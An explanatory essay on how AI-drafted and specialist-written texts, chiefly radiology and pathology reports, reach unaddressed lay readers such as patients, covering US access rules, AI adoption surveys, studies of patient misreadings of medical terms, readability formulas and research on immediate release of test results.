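# How AI systems should write for experts when lay readers will also read the text

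## Why AI text reaches readers it was not written for

Lay readers, people without training in a field, often read documents that specialists wrote for other specialists. For example, a radiologist writes a report on a scan for the doctor who ordered it, but in the United States the patient can usually open the report online as soon as it is final. AI systems now draft some of these documents and explain others, so the people who build and use these systems, like radiologists, have to account for the very different knowledge of people reading the same text.

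*Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) includes a real report of this kind, from an MRI scan of co-author Liz Salmi. She has a grade 2 astrocytoma, a slow-growing but malignant brain tumour, and has had surgery for it. The report describes a "new enhancing nodular FLAIR hyperintensity" at the front of the surgical cavity and calls it "suspicious for tumor progression". This means that a small lump has appeared since the January scan, and the radiologist suspects that the tumour is growing. The lump takes up contrast dye and looks bright on FLAIR, an MRI setting that darkens ordinary fluid so that abnormal tissue stands out. The report appeared in Salmi's patient portal, the website or app where patients read their medical records, when the radiologist signed it.

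Her oncologist needs to know where the change is, what it looks like, how it compares with the last scan and how strongly the radiologist suspects growth. Those facts bear on whether to scan again soon, take a biopsy or change the treatment. The sentence gives them in terse technical wording, which suits someone who reads the conclusion and then opens the scan to check it. *Decoding collaboration obstacles* surveyed neuroradiologists and the specialists who work with them. Of the 59 specialists, 37 said that they always look at the images themselves, and another 20 said that they usually do. For 23 of the 59, the impression (the short conclusion from which Salmi's sentence comes) was the main thing they read.

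Salmi reads the same words with different needs. Ross and colleagues point out that she is unsure what the technical phrase means and when her oncologist will call. She can find neither answer in the report. Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, similarly says in Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) that the report exists to help a medical expert take the next step, while the patient mainly wants to know "Am I OK?" Salmi is an experienced patient who has lived with the tumour for more than a decade and calls herself a veteran portal user. She would prefer to hear such news from her oncologist in person, but she would not wait 24 hours for that.

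Ross and colleagues mention no AI system in this story, and the mismatch does not depend on one. AI mostly changes how much effort it takes to address the mismatch. A radiologist with a full list of scans has little time to write a second account for each patient, whereas a language model can produce one in seconds, in whatever style its user requests. But a model that has no information about the patient's access has no particular reason to write for her.

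### Principals, addressees and unaddressed readers

A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system acts on, such as the company that deploys it or the person using it. The *addressee* of a text is the reader its author, human or machine, is writing for. An *unaddressed reader* is someone who reads a text written for someone else.

These roles do not always coincide. Suppose an AI tool had drafted Salmi's report. The radiologist using the tool and the hospital that installed it would both be principals. The oncologist would be the addressee but not a principal, since she never gives the tool an instruction. Salmi would be an unaddressed reader, and she could do something about the wording only if some AI system also took instructions from her.

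Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records*, reported in August that Oracle had made a patient portal with a built-in AI assistant available across the United States. The assistant uses the patient's chart to explain diagnoses, laboratory results and treatment options in plain language, and it answers questions such as how the patient's cholesterol has changed over the year. A patient who uses it is an unaddressed reader of the record, which clinicians wrote largely for each other, but she is also one of the assistant's principals, the parties whose instructions it follows. She can ask for another explanation if the first makes no sense to her, but her power is limited because the hospital and Oracle are principals too. By Oracle's own account, the assistant is not allowed to give medical advice or draw diagnostic conclusions. A patient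 in Salmi's position who asks whether her tumour has come back may therefore run into a restriction that somebody else set, and the answer she gets will depend on whose instructions prevail.

Patients can also become principals without a hospital's help, by giving their results to an AI themselves. Panner loaded his own scan report into a general-purpose AI model and got the reply that he looked fine overall but might want to ask a doctor a question or two. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly half of the doctors who responded said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results.

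A patient may read a report that an AI tool drafted for her radiologist. Aidoc's First Read, for example, analyses chest X-rays and generates preliminary report text. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has given the tool a breakthrough designation, which is used to speed up the review of promising devices but does not itself permit their sale. The patient is not one of First Read's principals. She gives it no instructions, cannot ask it to explain the text, and may not know that it exists. Yet the text is about her body and affects her more than it affects any of the tool's principals, and she may well read it before her own doctor does.

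Other unintended readers get the text because somebody forwards it. A lawyer has an AI system draft a memo for a colleague on the weak points of a case, and the colleague sends it to the client. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software largely on its own, summarises its work for the engineer who set the task, and the engineer pastes the summary into an email to a manager who must decide whether to release the product. Perhaps nobody knew, when the system produced the text, that the client or the manager would read it. In the radiology case, by contrast, the hospital knows in advance that every report will go to the portal and could tell the drafting tool so. Remedies that rely on naming the readers beforehand are therefore less useful for forwarded text.

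### The US information blocking rule

Radiologists began to consider patients as direct recipients of their reports only in the late 20th century, according to *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, an Italian study. In the US, the privacy rule known as HIPAA gave patients a legal right to their records but allowed providers up to thirty days to comply. A final rule of November 2026 shortens the limit to 15 days, as Pennic (2026) reported in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. Hospitals that offered portals commonly held results back so that the doctor could call first. The Mayo Clinic delayed radiology reports by 36 hours.

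The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law, changed this through the information blocking rule, which forbids health care providers and others to interfere unreasonably with access to electronic health information. The rule has applied to providers since 5 April 2021. It covered a limited set of data at first and, according to the College of American Pathologists' *information blocking fact sheet*, all electronic health information after 6 October 2022.

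The federal office for health information technology (ONC, 2021) states that the rule does not require providers to offer information unasked. Once a patient requests it, however, providers must respond promptly, and unnecessary delay may count as interference. This is narrower than what accounts of the rule often describe, which is a mandate to let patients see a test result as soon as it is final, whether or not a clinician has seen it.

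JD Supra's *The Information Blocking Rule* gives an example of possible interference in which a patient logs in to the portal and a result the provider already has is missing "for any period of time". Logging in is, in effect, a request for the result. ONC also warned providers against blanket delays on broad classes of routine results, according to the Indiana State Medical Association's *Information blocking*. The rule has eight exceptions, and the pathologists' fact sheet treats delay as generally a decision for the ordering clinician in the context of the relationship with the patient. A hospital that handles thousands of results a day can hardly make that decision for each one. Releasing every result automatically and immediately is simpler and legally safer, and many health systems have chosen to do so.

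Radiology reports are written for doctors, but patients can often read them first. On 15 January 2022, the Mayo Clinic ended its 36-hour delay in releasing these reports to patients. Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*, compared how quickly patients opened their reports before and after the change. The study covers a single institution and only reports that patients opened within a day of release. Among outpatients in this group, the median time from release to opening fell from 4.9 hours to 1.1 hours, in addition to the 36 hours saved by ending the delay. A doctor who is seeing other patients all morning can easily open the report after the patient does. Imaging Technology News cites research in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* which found that patients view 44% of radiology reports before the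 ordering doctor does.

Most patients say they want this access, and the rule looks settled for now. In *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, Vaidya (2026) reported in October that ONC had loosened its requirements for health software but put off decisions on information blocking. Ross and colleagues note that some states are moving to allow exceptions.

Patients outside the United States also read records written for clinicians. In England, general practitioners have had to offer adult patients online access to new entries in their records since 31 October 2023, according to *Generative Language Models and Open Notes* (Blease, Torous and colleagues, 2024). Sweden introduced online access in one of its 21 regions in 2012 and extended it to the whole country by 2018.

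### How much clinical text AI now drafts

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the fullest count of US hospitals using generative AI, the kind that produces new text. It covers 2,203 hospitals that answered a national survey between April and October 2025. Some 77% used generative AI, up from 32% in 2024. The American Medical Association asked individual physicians a similar question in January and February 2026. The table compares the two surveys, though their categories match only roughly.

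| Text that AI drafts | Usual addressee | Hospitals using AI for it, 2025 | Physicians using AI for it, 2026 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | Clinicians | 73% | 28% (21%), including billing codes and charts |
| Replies to patients' portal messages | Patient | 42% | 19% (9%) |
| Discharge summaries or instructions | Patient | 34% | 30% (20%), including care plans and progress notes |
| Chart summaries | Clinicians | 33% for nursing handoffs, 26% for transfers of care | 28% (12%) |
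| Answers from a patient-facing chatbot | Patient | 32% | no comparable figure |

The hospital figures are higher partly because a hospital counts as a user even if only some of its staff have the tool. The physicians' answers are probably a better guide to everyday practice, but they also show only whether a doctor uses AI for a task, not how many notes or letters the doctor writes with it.

Visit notes top the hospital list and are the most direct example of text reaching readers it was not written for. Hospitals draft them with ambient scribes. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes how the software records the conversation between patient and clinician, with consent, and a language model turns the recording into a formatted draft. The clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft, and the note then enters a record that the patient can open. In Becker's Hospital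 Review's *How 3 systems use AI notes to help patients*, Jonah Feldman, a medical director at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, calls such notes "truly a physician-to-physician communication". The same article describes a different arrangement at the Cleveland Clinic, where the system produces both a physician's note and a patient summary from one visit, and a physician reviews the summary before it goes out.

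Scribes are less common elsewhere. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025 and found that 14% used a scribe and a further 39% intended to start soon.

Replies to patients are a simpler case, since the patient is the addressee. Demand for help with them is easy to understand, because the number of messages patients write to their doctors rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). But a hospital with the drafting feature may send few of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots among them, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those. Use has probably grown since then, since the share of physicians who draft replies with AI roughly doubled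 between the two American Medical Association surveys.

There is less evidence about radiology reports. Richwine and colleagues asked about help with interpreting medical images, which 55% of hospitals used, but did not ask separately about drafting the report. The company Rad AI projects that its reporting software will reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). This is a vendor's forecast about customers who have chosen its product, and it does not measure how much of each report the AI writes. Even so, AI could soon write the first draft of sentences like the one in Salmi's report at many hospitals.

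A tool drafting that sentence could keep the radiologist's usual wording, which the oncologist needs. It could also add a line for Salmi or write her a separate account. The vendor, the hospital and the radiologist all have some control over which of these the tool does, but Salmi has almost none unless she has an assistant of her own.

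## How lay readers misread specialist text

Salmi and her oncologist read the same report, but the radiologist had chosen its words for the oncologist. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, call this audience design. Whenever people communicate, they shape what they say for particular listeners and what those listeners know at that moment, and they do not expect just anyone to understand. In Clark and Murphy's example, two friends have just watched a woman get up from a chair and leave. One of them can point at the empty chair and say that the woman's name is Veronica, and the other will understand, but someone who comes in a minute later will not.

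Audience design saves effort because writers can leave out what their readers already know. A radiologist who writes "FLAIR hyperintensity" for an oncologist doesn't have to explain how MRI works. A reader without that knowledge has to guess what the writer left out, and may guess wrong.

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, compared how well a speaker's partner and an outsider understood the speaker. The speaker described 12 abstract figures to the partner, who had to put them in the right order, and the two could talk freely. Overhearers, who heard every word but could not speak, tried to arrange the same figures and were less accurate than the partners. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, summarises this and similar experiments. Overhearers who started listening in the third round did worse than those who heard the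 whole conversation, though outsiders in all these experiments did far better than chance.

The addressee's advantage comes largely from being able to interrupt. If "the one with its arm out" fits two figures, she can ask which arm, and the speaker will try again. Once she understands, the speaker moves on, even if the overhearer is still confused. Over several rounds the pair also settle on short names for the figures, and a latecomer has missed the discussion that gave them meaning. Speakers have to make up for this later. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that references became less efficient when a speaker's new partner had only overheard the earlier talk.

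Patients read reports rather than overhear them, so a written version of the task is a closer match. Boyce and colleagues gave transcripts of online matching games to people who hadn't played. In one experiment, 60 participants each read 60 transcripts and picked the figure being described from a set of 12. They were right 62% of the time, compared with the 8.3% expected from guessing. An exploratory analysis found that outsiders did much better with descriptions that resembled what other players had written than with more private wording.

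The medical terms in a report have standard definitions that a patient can look up, unlike the nicknames for abstract figures in these games. But a radiologist and an oncologist share years of training, whereas the players began without any special shared background. The patient lacks both that training and the chance to interrupt, so the patient probably has the harder task.

### Ordinary words with a special meaning

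Lay readers misunderstand specialist text when they take a word in its everyday sense and the specialist means something else by it. "Negative" is a well-known example. It usually describes something unwelcome, as in "negative feedback", but a negative cancer test is good news. Korngiebel and West (2022), in *Patient Recommendations for the Content and Design of Electronic Returns*, interviewed 59 patients in Washington State who had received genetic test results through a portal. One described an "immediate gut-wrenching reaction" to the word, even though she knew what it meant in a test result. Another, whose test for a genetic marker came back negative, asked whether that was thumbs up or thumbs down.

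In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults without medical or nursing training at the 2021 Minnesota State Fair to measure how often people understand such phrases correctly. A die roll decided whether each person read the phrases or heard an actor speak them, and the format made a significant difference for only two of the 13 phrases. Respondents chose from answers such as "good news", "bad news" and "unsure" for some phrases, and wrote what they thought the doctor meant for others.

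| Phrase | What the clinician means | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "you do not have an infection in your blood" | No blood infection | 97% |
| Cancer screening "results are negative" | The test found no cancer | 96% |
| "Your blood culture was negative" | No blood infection | 87% |
| "Your chest x-ray was unremarkable" | Nothing of concern | 80% |
| "your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
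| "nothing by mouth after 4 pm" | Do not eat or drink | 75% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread to the lymph nodes | 67% |
| "neuro exam is grossly intact" | Broadly normal nerve function | 41% |
| "there were bugs in your urine" | A urinary tract infection | 29% |
| X-ray findings "were quite impressive" | Usually bad news | 20% |
| "You will need to be NPO at 8 am" | Do not eat or drink | 11% |
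| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
| "the patient has an occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

The lowest scores are partly a result of the format, because writing out the meaning of "febrile" is harder than ticking a box. The format doesn't explain the result for "impressive". Respondents only had to decide whether an impressive X-ray was good or bad news, and fewer than half answered correctly, evidently because the everyday sense of the word misled many of them. "Occult" had a similar effect, and more people connected an occult infection with a curse than knew that it was hidden.

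Two pairs of phrases show how much wording affects understanding when the message stays the same. For the blood infection, avoiding the word "negative" raised the share of correct answers from 87% to 97%. Replacing the abbreviation NPO, from the Latin for "nothing by mouth", with its English equivalent raised the share from 11% to 75%. A quarter of respondents still got the English version wrong, since people don't say "by mouth" when they talk about meals in everyday life. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest telling people not to eat or drink anything.

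Public understanding of some phrases may have improved. In a 2001 British survey that Gotlieb and colleagues use for comparison, only 52% of 105 adults knew that a progressing tumour was bad news, and 43% understood positive nodes. The Covid-19 pandemic, which made talk of positive and negative tests common, may account for some of the change, though the two samples also come from different countries. The Minnesota respondents were unusually well educated, with 65% holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of Americans. They had also chosen to walk into a university research building at a fair. Less educated readers might do worse, but education made a significant difference for only two of the phrases, "unremarkable" and "nothing by mouth", so a writer cannot assume that a patient with a degree will understand specialist text.

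Writers can easily overlook everyday words that have a specialist meaning, because they do not look technical. A clinician, or a language model told to remove jargon, may replace every Latin term in a report but leave "impressive". Lay readers have no reason to look the word up either. Even the expert a report is written for may misread such words. *Patient experience of imaging reports* (Rogers, Willis and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which radiologists and other clinicians differed over what common report terms such as "normal" meant.

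### Unknown terms

Readers who meet an unknown term at least know that they are missing something. *Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes* (Lalor, Levy and colleagues, 2024) quotes a note that approves a patient for bariatric surgery "from a GI standpoint" and adds that "he will need to continue daily PPI administration". GI stands for gastrointestinal, and a PPI, or proton pump inhibitor, is a drug that reduces stomach acid. The patient only has to keep taking a pill every day, but the note identifies the pill by an abbreviation.

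Lalor and colleagues asked 270 laypeople, recruited online, to mark the terms they did not know in 20 sentences from hospital records. After the researchers set aside common words, the sentences contained 325 candidate terms. People marked 25.6% of these on average, or about four per sentence, but individuals ranged from 1.2% to 57.5%. Education again made little difference, as people with a master's degree marked about as many terms as those who had stopped at high school.

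Six experts who write definitions for a patient dictionary looked at the same sentences and expected laypeople to need help with 59% of the terms. They were choosing terms for a dictionary that has to serve everybody, so this is not necessarily a large overestimate. If a term counts as jargon when at least three of the 270 laypeople marked it, 59% of the terms are also jargon by the laypeople's markings, and the experts found 92% of these. People can evidently find most unfamiliar terms when that is their task and they have time for it, but a doctor writing notes between appointments doesn't have that task or the time for it.

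There are probably more problem terms than the laypeople marked, because people can think they know a word and be wrong. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* (Coleman and Lin, 2026) cites research in which patients misunderstood familiar terms such as "fracture" and "benign". Looking up a term does not always help. The abbreviation MAP, for example, can stand for "muscle action potential" or "mean arterial pressure", and a reader needs some medical knowledge to tell which one the doctor meant.

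### Hedges, minor findings and omissions

Lay readers can misread a sentence even when they know every word. A radiologist who "cannot exclude" a small fracture usually means that the images are inconclusive. The phrase covers a wide range of probabilities. The doctor who ordered the scan can narrow the range by examining the patient, asking how the injury happened and remembering how freely this radiologist uses the phrase. The patient, who has only the words, may take them as a hint that the bone is broken or as reassurance that nobody saw a break. Salmi faced a similar problem with "suspicious for tumor progression", which does not indicate how likely growth is.

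It is unclear how often patients misread such hedges. Rogers and colleagues list "subtle caveats" among the things that make imaging reports complex, but none of the phrases tested at the Minnesota State Fair took the form "cannot exclude". But the problem is easy to imagine when an engineer forwards the coding agent's summary to her manager. Suppose the summary lists no regressions (newly broken features) in the code paths the agent tested. The engineer knows which paths the tests leave out, but the manager may conclude that nothing is broken.

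Reports also contain incidental findings, which are things the radiologist noticed while looking for something else. A scan for back pain may show a simple kidney cyst, which is common and almost always harmless. The radiologist records it for completeness, and the referring doctor skips over it. The patient finds it in the same list as the worn disc that explains her pain. The wording doesn't show her which one the doctor will ignore, so she may ask for tests she does not need. But the patient's attention can also be useful. Rogers and colleagues mention that patients with access to their reports can follow up findings that a doctor considered clinically insignificant. The doctor may have been wrong, or may not have known about a symptom that the finding explains.

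Experts also learn to interpret omissions. Baun, Vogsen and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective of Patients With Metastatic Breast Cancer on Electronic Access*, studied women in Denmark who had scans every three months to check on breast cancer that had spread. One woman noticed that a report did not mention something she had expected to see. She thought it had probably gone, but wondered whether the radiologist had missed it this time. An oncologist could check by comparing the images, but the Danish portal showed patients only the text. The woman said that having the pictures would be "fantastic".

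### Reports that leave out what happens next

The Danish portal had a built-in dictionary, and the women Baun and colleagues interviewed used it often, but it did not solve their main difficulty. One of them knew that progression meant growth and roughly what metastases were, but still asked, "what does it mean if they are in three or four bones". She wanted to know how much worse this was than one bone and what her doctors would do about it, which a definition of "metastasis" does not explain.

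The radiologist has a good reason to leave treatment advice out of the report. Treatment depends on earlier drugs, other test results and the patient's wishes, and the oncologist knows more about all of these. But the patient receives the report without the oncologist's decision, sometimes days before she can ask about it.

Rogers and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of patients' experience of imaging reports, including the Danish one, and in nine of them patients struggled to understand the reports. The most common theme was confusion about the overall message, rather than difficulty with individual terms. Most of the studies are American, and several rely on comments that patients volunteered or questions they posted online. People who understood their report have less reason to post a question about it, so the review is better evidence of what confuses patients than of how many are confused.

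The patients Korngiebel and West interviewed had similar complaints. One felt overwhelmed by jargon and "underwhelmed at the same time by how little is actually said". Another wanted the conclusion before the details, citing the US Navy's rule of "bottom line up front". Several asked for next steps. Even a clear conclusion can need more explanation than it gets. For instance, a negative genetic test can mean something different for a patient with a strong family history of the disease than for one without.

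Pathology reports, which describe tissue from a biopsy or an operation, have the same problem and often carry worse news. *Forgotten clientele* (Steimetz, Mostafidi and colleagues, 2024) reviews recommendations for making them more patient-centred and notes that complex reports often leave patients confused, concerned and stressed. Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which in practice runs from 6 to 10. A man with a score of 6 may reasonably think he is in the middle of a ten-point scale, when he has the lowest grade of cancer.

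In *Patient‐centred pathology reporting improves patient experience and understanding of disease*, Al Saffar, Thomson and colleagues (2024) tested patient-centred reports in a randomised trial of men in Melbourne who had had surgery to remove the prostate because of cancer. The reports improved both the men's experience and their understanding of the disease. Because the reports were assigned at random, differences in education or experience between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. At least part of the misunderstanding therefore comes from how pathologists write, and better writing can reduce it. However, the trial covered only one disease in one city, and men who understood more with the patient-centred reports may still not have understood enough.

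### Documented and feared harms

Doctors and patients worry that misread reports will cause distress, needless visits and missed follow-up. The evidence for distress is the strongest. One woman in the Danish study opened her scan result on a Friday afternoon and saw that her cancer had grown seriously. She could not reach the hospital, and she and her family spent the weekend knowing the result. Afterwards she stopped reading her results online and waited to hear them from her doctor.

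But this woman understood the report correctly. Her distress came from the news and from having nobody to ask about it. She would have learned the same thing from plainer wording, perhaps a little faster. Studies that count distress after patients read their results therefore don't measure misunderstanding, and a better text can prevent only part of the distress.

Needless visits are harder to prove. Of the 15 women in the Danish survey who read their scan results online, five had urgently needed to discuss them with their oncologist. Some phoned the oncology department or their general practitioner, some called the scanning department, and others waited for their appointment. The calls took clinicians' time, but it would be wrong to call them needless, because the women had metastatic cancer and some may have had good reasons to call. To show that misreading causes unnecessary contact, researchers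 would have to compare what each patient believed with what the report meant, and then judge whether the call was worthwhile.

Missed follow-up is the most worrying possibility and has the least evidence behind it. A patient who takes "positive nodes" as good news might not chase a late appointment. That misreading is plausible, since a third of the people surveyed at the Minnesota State Fair did not understand the phrase. But the survey asked about an imaginary operation, and most patients with cancer in their lymph nodes will hear from a doctor even if they misread the report. The risk is probably greater for less dramatic findings, such as one that calls for a repeat scan in six months, because the patient may be the only person who remembers the scan is due.

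Fear of these harms can keep some patients from reading their results. In the Danish survey, 12 of 34 women saw the risk of reading bad news or misinterpreting a result as a disadvantage of online access. Women who had never opened their scan results said that they did not want to see them without a clinician's support, or that they expected to hear everything at their next appointment. Waiting spared them some distress, but they missed benefits that the other women valued, such as the chance to prepare questions before seeing the doctor.

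### What a readability grade measures

Hospitals and researchers often judge whether a text suits lay readers by its readability grade, an estimate of the school grade a reader needs to have reached. Health communication researchers most often use the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, set out as follows:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

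Longer sentences and words raise a text's reading grade level. Coleman and Lin report that experts recommend a fifth- or sixth-grade level for health information. Rogers and colleagues cite an American study in which only 4% of radiology reports were readable at the average adult's level.

The readability formula is consistent and easy to run on thousands of texts, which makes it attractive for checking AI output. Trials of AI-written simplifications often report its scores. But it counts only words, sentences and syllables, so it cannot detect most of the misreadings described in this section.

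The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which grades text by sentence length and syllables per word, gives "The nodes are positive" a grade of 3.7, suitable for a nine-year-old. "The tumor is progressing" has the same number of words but one more syllable, which raises its grade to 6.6. In the Minnesota survey, however, 67% of people understood that positive nodes were bad news, compared with 79% for a progressing tumor.

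Reading grade and understanding match even less well for other phrases from the survey. "Have you been febrile?" has a grade of 0.7, below the first year of school, but only 9% of adults understood it. The full sentence telling patients they had no infection in their blood has a grade of 3.6, almost the same as the sentence about the nodes, and 97% understood it.

Single sentences are a harsh test of the formula, which is more reliable for passages of at least 100 words because one odd sentence then has less effect on the average. But a longer passage does not solve the problem with "positive", since the formula still doesn't measure what the word means to the reader. One misunderstood sentence can also matter more to a patient than the rest of the passage.

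Coleman and Lin found the same gap in messages from doctors to patients. Nine first-year residents at a hospital in Oregon took a course on clear communication, and the researchers compared 421 of their portal messages from the three months before and after its final session. Unexplained jargon fell from 7.2 to 6.3 terms per 100 words, a borderline result, while the average readability grade did not change. The grade alone would not have shown the change in vocabulary. The study had no control group, and its definition of jargon was broad enough to include the word "doctor".

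The readability grade can also improve without the text becoming easier to read. Coleman and Lin's course advised residents to end bulleted items with full stops, because automatic calculators then count each item as a sentence. This shortens the average sentence and lowers the grade without changing the words.

Adding a helpful explanation can raise a text's reading grade. "Your nodes are positive" has a grade of 3.7, while "Your nodes are positive, which means that the cancer has spread to them" has a grade of 4.0. A writer who wants the lowest score would cut the second half, which tells the patient that the cancer has spread.

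## What happens when patients read test results at once

The visitors to the Minnesota State Fair judged sentences about imaginary patients. Many US health systems now release every result as soon as it is final, so researchers can study people reading their own test results.

Accounts of immediate release often treat four outcomes as one: whether patients want results immediately, whether they understand them, whether reading them causes distress, and what care they seek or get afterwards. One patient can do well on some and badly on others. A woman might want her biopsy report at once, misread it as good news, feel relieved and miss an appointment she needed.

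The most quoted figure comes from Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), who found that 95.7% of patients wanted to keep getting results immediately (*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*). Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026) asked patients how anxious they had felt before and after looking at their results (*Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*). Richwine (2026) used a national survey that also reached people who never open a portal (*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). Bell, Pipito and colleagues (2026) studied people who could choose whether to see a genetic result before a counsellor explained it (*Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*).

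| Study | Place and date of survey | People analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steitz and colleagues | Four academic medical centres, May 2022 | 8,139 patients and carers who had opened results in a portal | 18.8% |
| Suresh and colleagues | Vanderbilt University Medical Center, September to November 2025 | 13,898 patients whose records showed that they had viewed results | 19.6% |
| Richwine | United States, March to September 2024 | 6,045 adults with test results in the past year | 27.3% |
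| Bell and colleagues | University of Pennsylvania, tests from September 2024 to February 2025 | 153 patients tested for inherited cancer risk | 11.2% |

Most people invited to each survey did not answer, and those who did may like portals more than the rest. Only Richwine weighted the answers to resemble the national population.

### Wanting immediate access

Steitz and colleagues emailed a survey to people who had opened a test result through a patient portal during the first year of the information blocking rule. Of the 7,859 who answered a question about when they wanted results, 7,520 (95.7%) wanted to keep receiving them as soon as they were available, even if their clinician had not yet reviewed them. The share was almost the same (95.3%) among people whose results were not normal.

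This sample leaves out patients who avoid the portal, like the Danish woman who stopped reading her scan results online. It also over-represents people who are comfortable with medical information. About a third of respondents had a master's degree or doctorate, and 18% worked for a health care organisation. Three of the four centres recruited from registries of patients who had already agreed to take part in research. These biases could account for several percentage points, but they could hardly produce a majority this large.

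When Suresh and colleagues asked patients what they planned to do next time, 88.3% said they would look immediately, 5.6% said they would wait to speak to a clinician, and 6.1% were unsure. The 88.3% is lower than the earlier figure but consistent with it, since a patient can want the result to be available and still decide not to open it.

Earlier surveys had suggested that patients were much more reluctant to receive serious results through a portal. Bell and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than 8,000 patients in which 57% found it acceptable to release strep test results this way, but only 17% found it acceptable for cancer tests. Catherine DesRoches, who co-wrote the 2023 survey and directs the OpenNotes initiative for sharing records with patients, suggested a reason in an interview with ONC. She said that people asked about a hypothetical test imagine the worst case, while people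 with real experience often find that it was all right.

This is plausible, but most real results are not the worst case. In the 2023 survey, 57% of respondents had normal results and three-quarters had had blood tests. The "not normal" group covers everything from slightly raised cholesterol to a tumour. So the survey shows that patients like the arrangement as they usually experience it, but it is much weaker evidence about people who learned from a portal that they had cancer.

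### Distress before and after reading

Steitz and colleagues also asked people who saw a result before hearing from a clinician whether it had changed how worried they were. Of 5,473 people, 45.9% were less worried and 7.5% were more worried. Later papers often quote a comparison by type of result, in which 16.5% of people with abnormal results (403 of 2,442) were more worried, against 5.0% of those with normal results (294 of 5,918).

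Those last counts cannot be numbers of people. The two groups add up to 8,360, but only 8,139 people took part in the survey, and only 3,582 of them described their results as normal. The groups also include 697 reports of being more worried, although only 411 respondents reported this overall. Most likely, the analysis counted people once for each type of test they had had. Respondents could tick several types, and the paper's figures for blood tests and imaging alone add up to 6,870.

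If so, a patient who had both a blood test and a scan is counted twice in the 16.5% and 5.0% figures, and neither is strictly a percentage of patients. The difference in worry between abnormal and normal results is probably still real. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the odds of greater worry were 2.71 times as high with an abnormal result as with a normal one (99% confidence interval 1.96 to 3.74).

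Three years later, Suresh and colleagues found that anxiety rose in a smaller share of patients. They added questions to the survey that Vanderbilt routinely sends after appointments, and checked records to confirm that each patient had viewed results in the previous 45 days. While waiting for their results, 28.0% had been at least somewhat worried. After seeing them, 4.6% (629 people) were more anxious, and most of the others were less anxious or felt the same.

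Patients who were more anxious while waiting for their results were more likely to become more anxious after reading them. This increase in anxiety was significantly linked to tests that could diagnose cancer (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.10), but not to abnormal results (1.17, 0.96 to 1.43).

The main weakness is that patients reported their earlier anxiety from memory, after seeing the results. Patients who got good news may play down how frightened they had been, and those who got bad news may feel that they had known all along. The researchers also wrote the anxiety questions themselves and had not validated them.

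The two studies define "abnormal" differently, which may explain why they appear to disagree about abnormal results. Steitz and colleagues used the patient's own description, while Suresh and colleagues used the medical record, in which two-thirds of patients had at least one abnormal result among a typical six tests. Laboratories flag values even slightly outside the usual range, and a patient may reasonably ignore these. The anxiety questions also covered recent results in general, so a patient's answer might not have been about the flagged test.

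Neither study separates fear of the news from confusion about the text, so the 4.6% and the 16.5% include people whom different wording would not have helped. Both figures also leave out people who misread bad news as good and felt better.

Some of the distress comes before patients have a result to read. *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2025) used two years of Vanderbilt's portal logs to count how often patients opened the list of results before a new one had arrived and left without reading anything. Patients did this while waiting for 25.9% of the 968,774 results they eventually read. The share was 39.3% for the most sensitive category, which Vanderbilt used to hold back for 14 days, and 24.9% for results it had always released immediately.

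Refreshing may be a sign of worry, but the researchers did not ask the patients, and someone who is just organised or curious would also refresh. The sensitive category is also less alarming than it sounds. Women received 91% of those results, which suggests that many came from routine cervical screening.

In interviews for *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, a study of a low-income community, many participants said that waiting for a clinician to contact them made them more anxious than getting the result, even a bad one. This finding matters because most respondents to the big surveys were well-educated white patients.

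### Understanding

Steitz told ONC that the 2023 survey had not measured whether patients understood their results. It did record whether they had looked for more information, and 3,015 of the 5,318 people who answered that question had. About 70% of those 3,015 searched the internet. The paper gives this share as 39.9% because its denominator includes the 2,303 people who had not looked for information.

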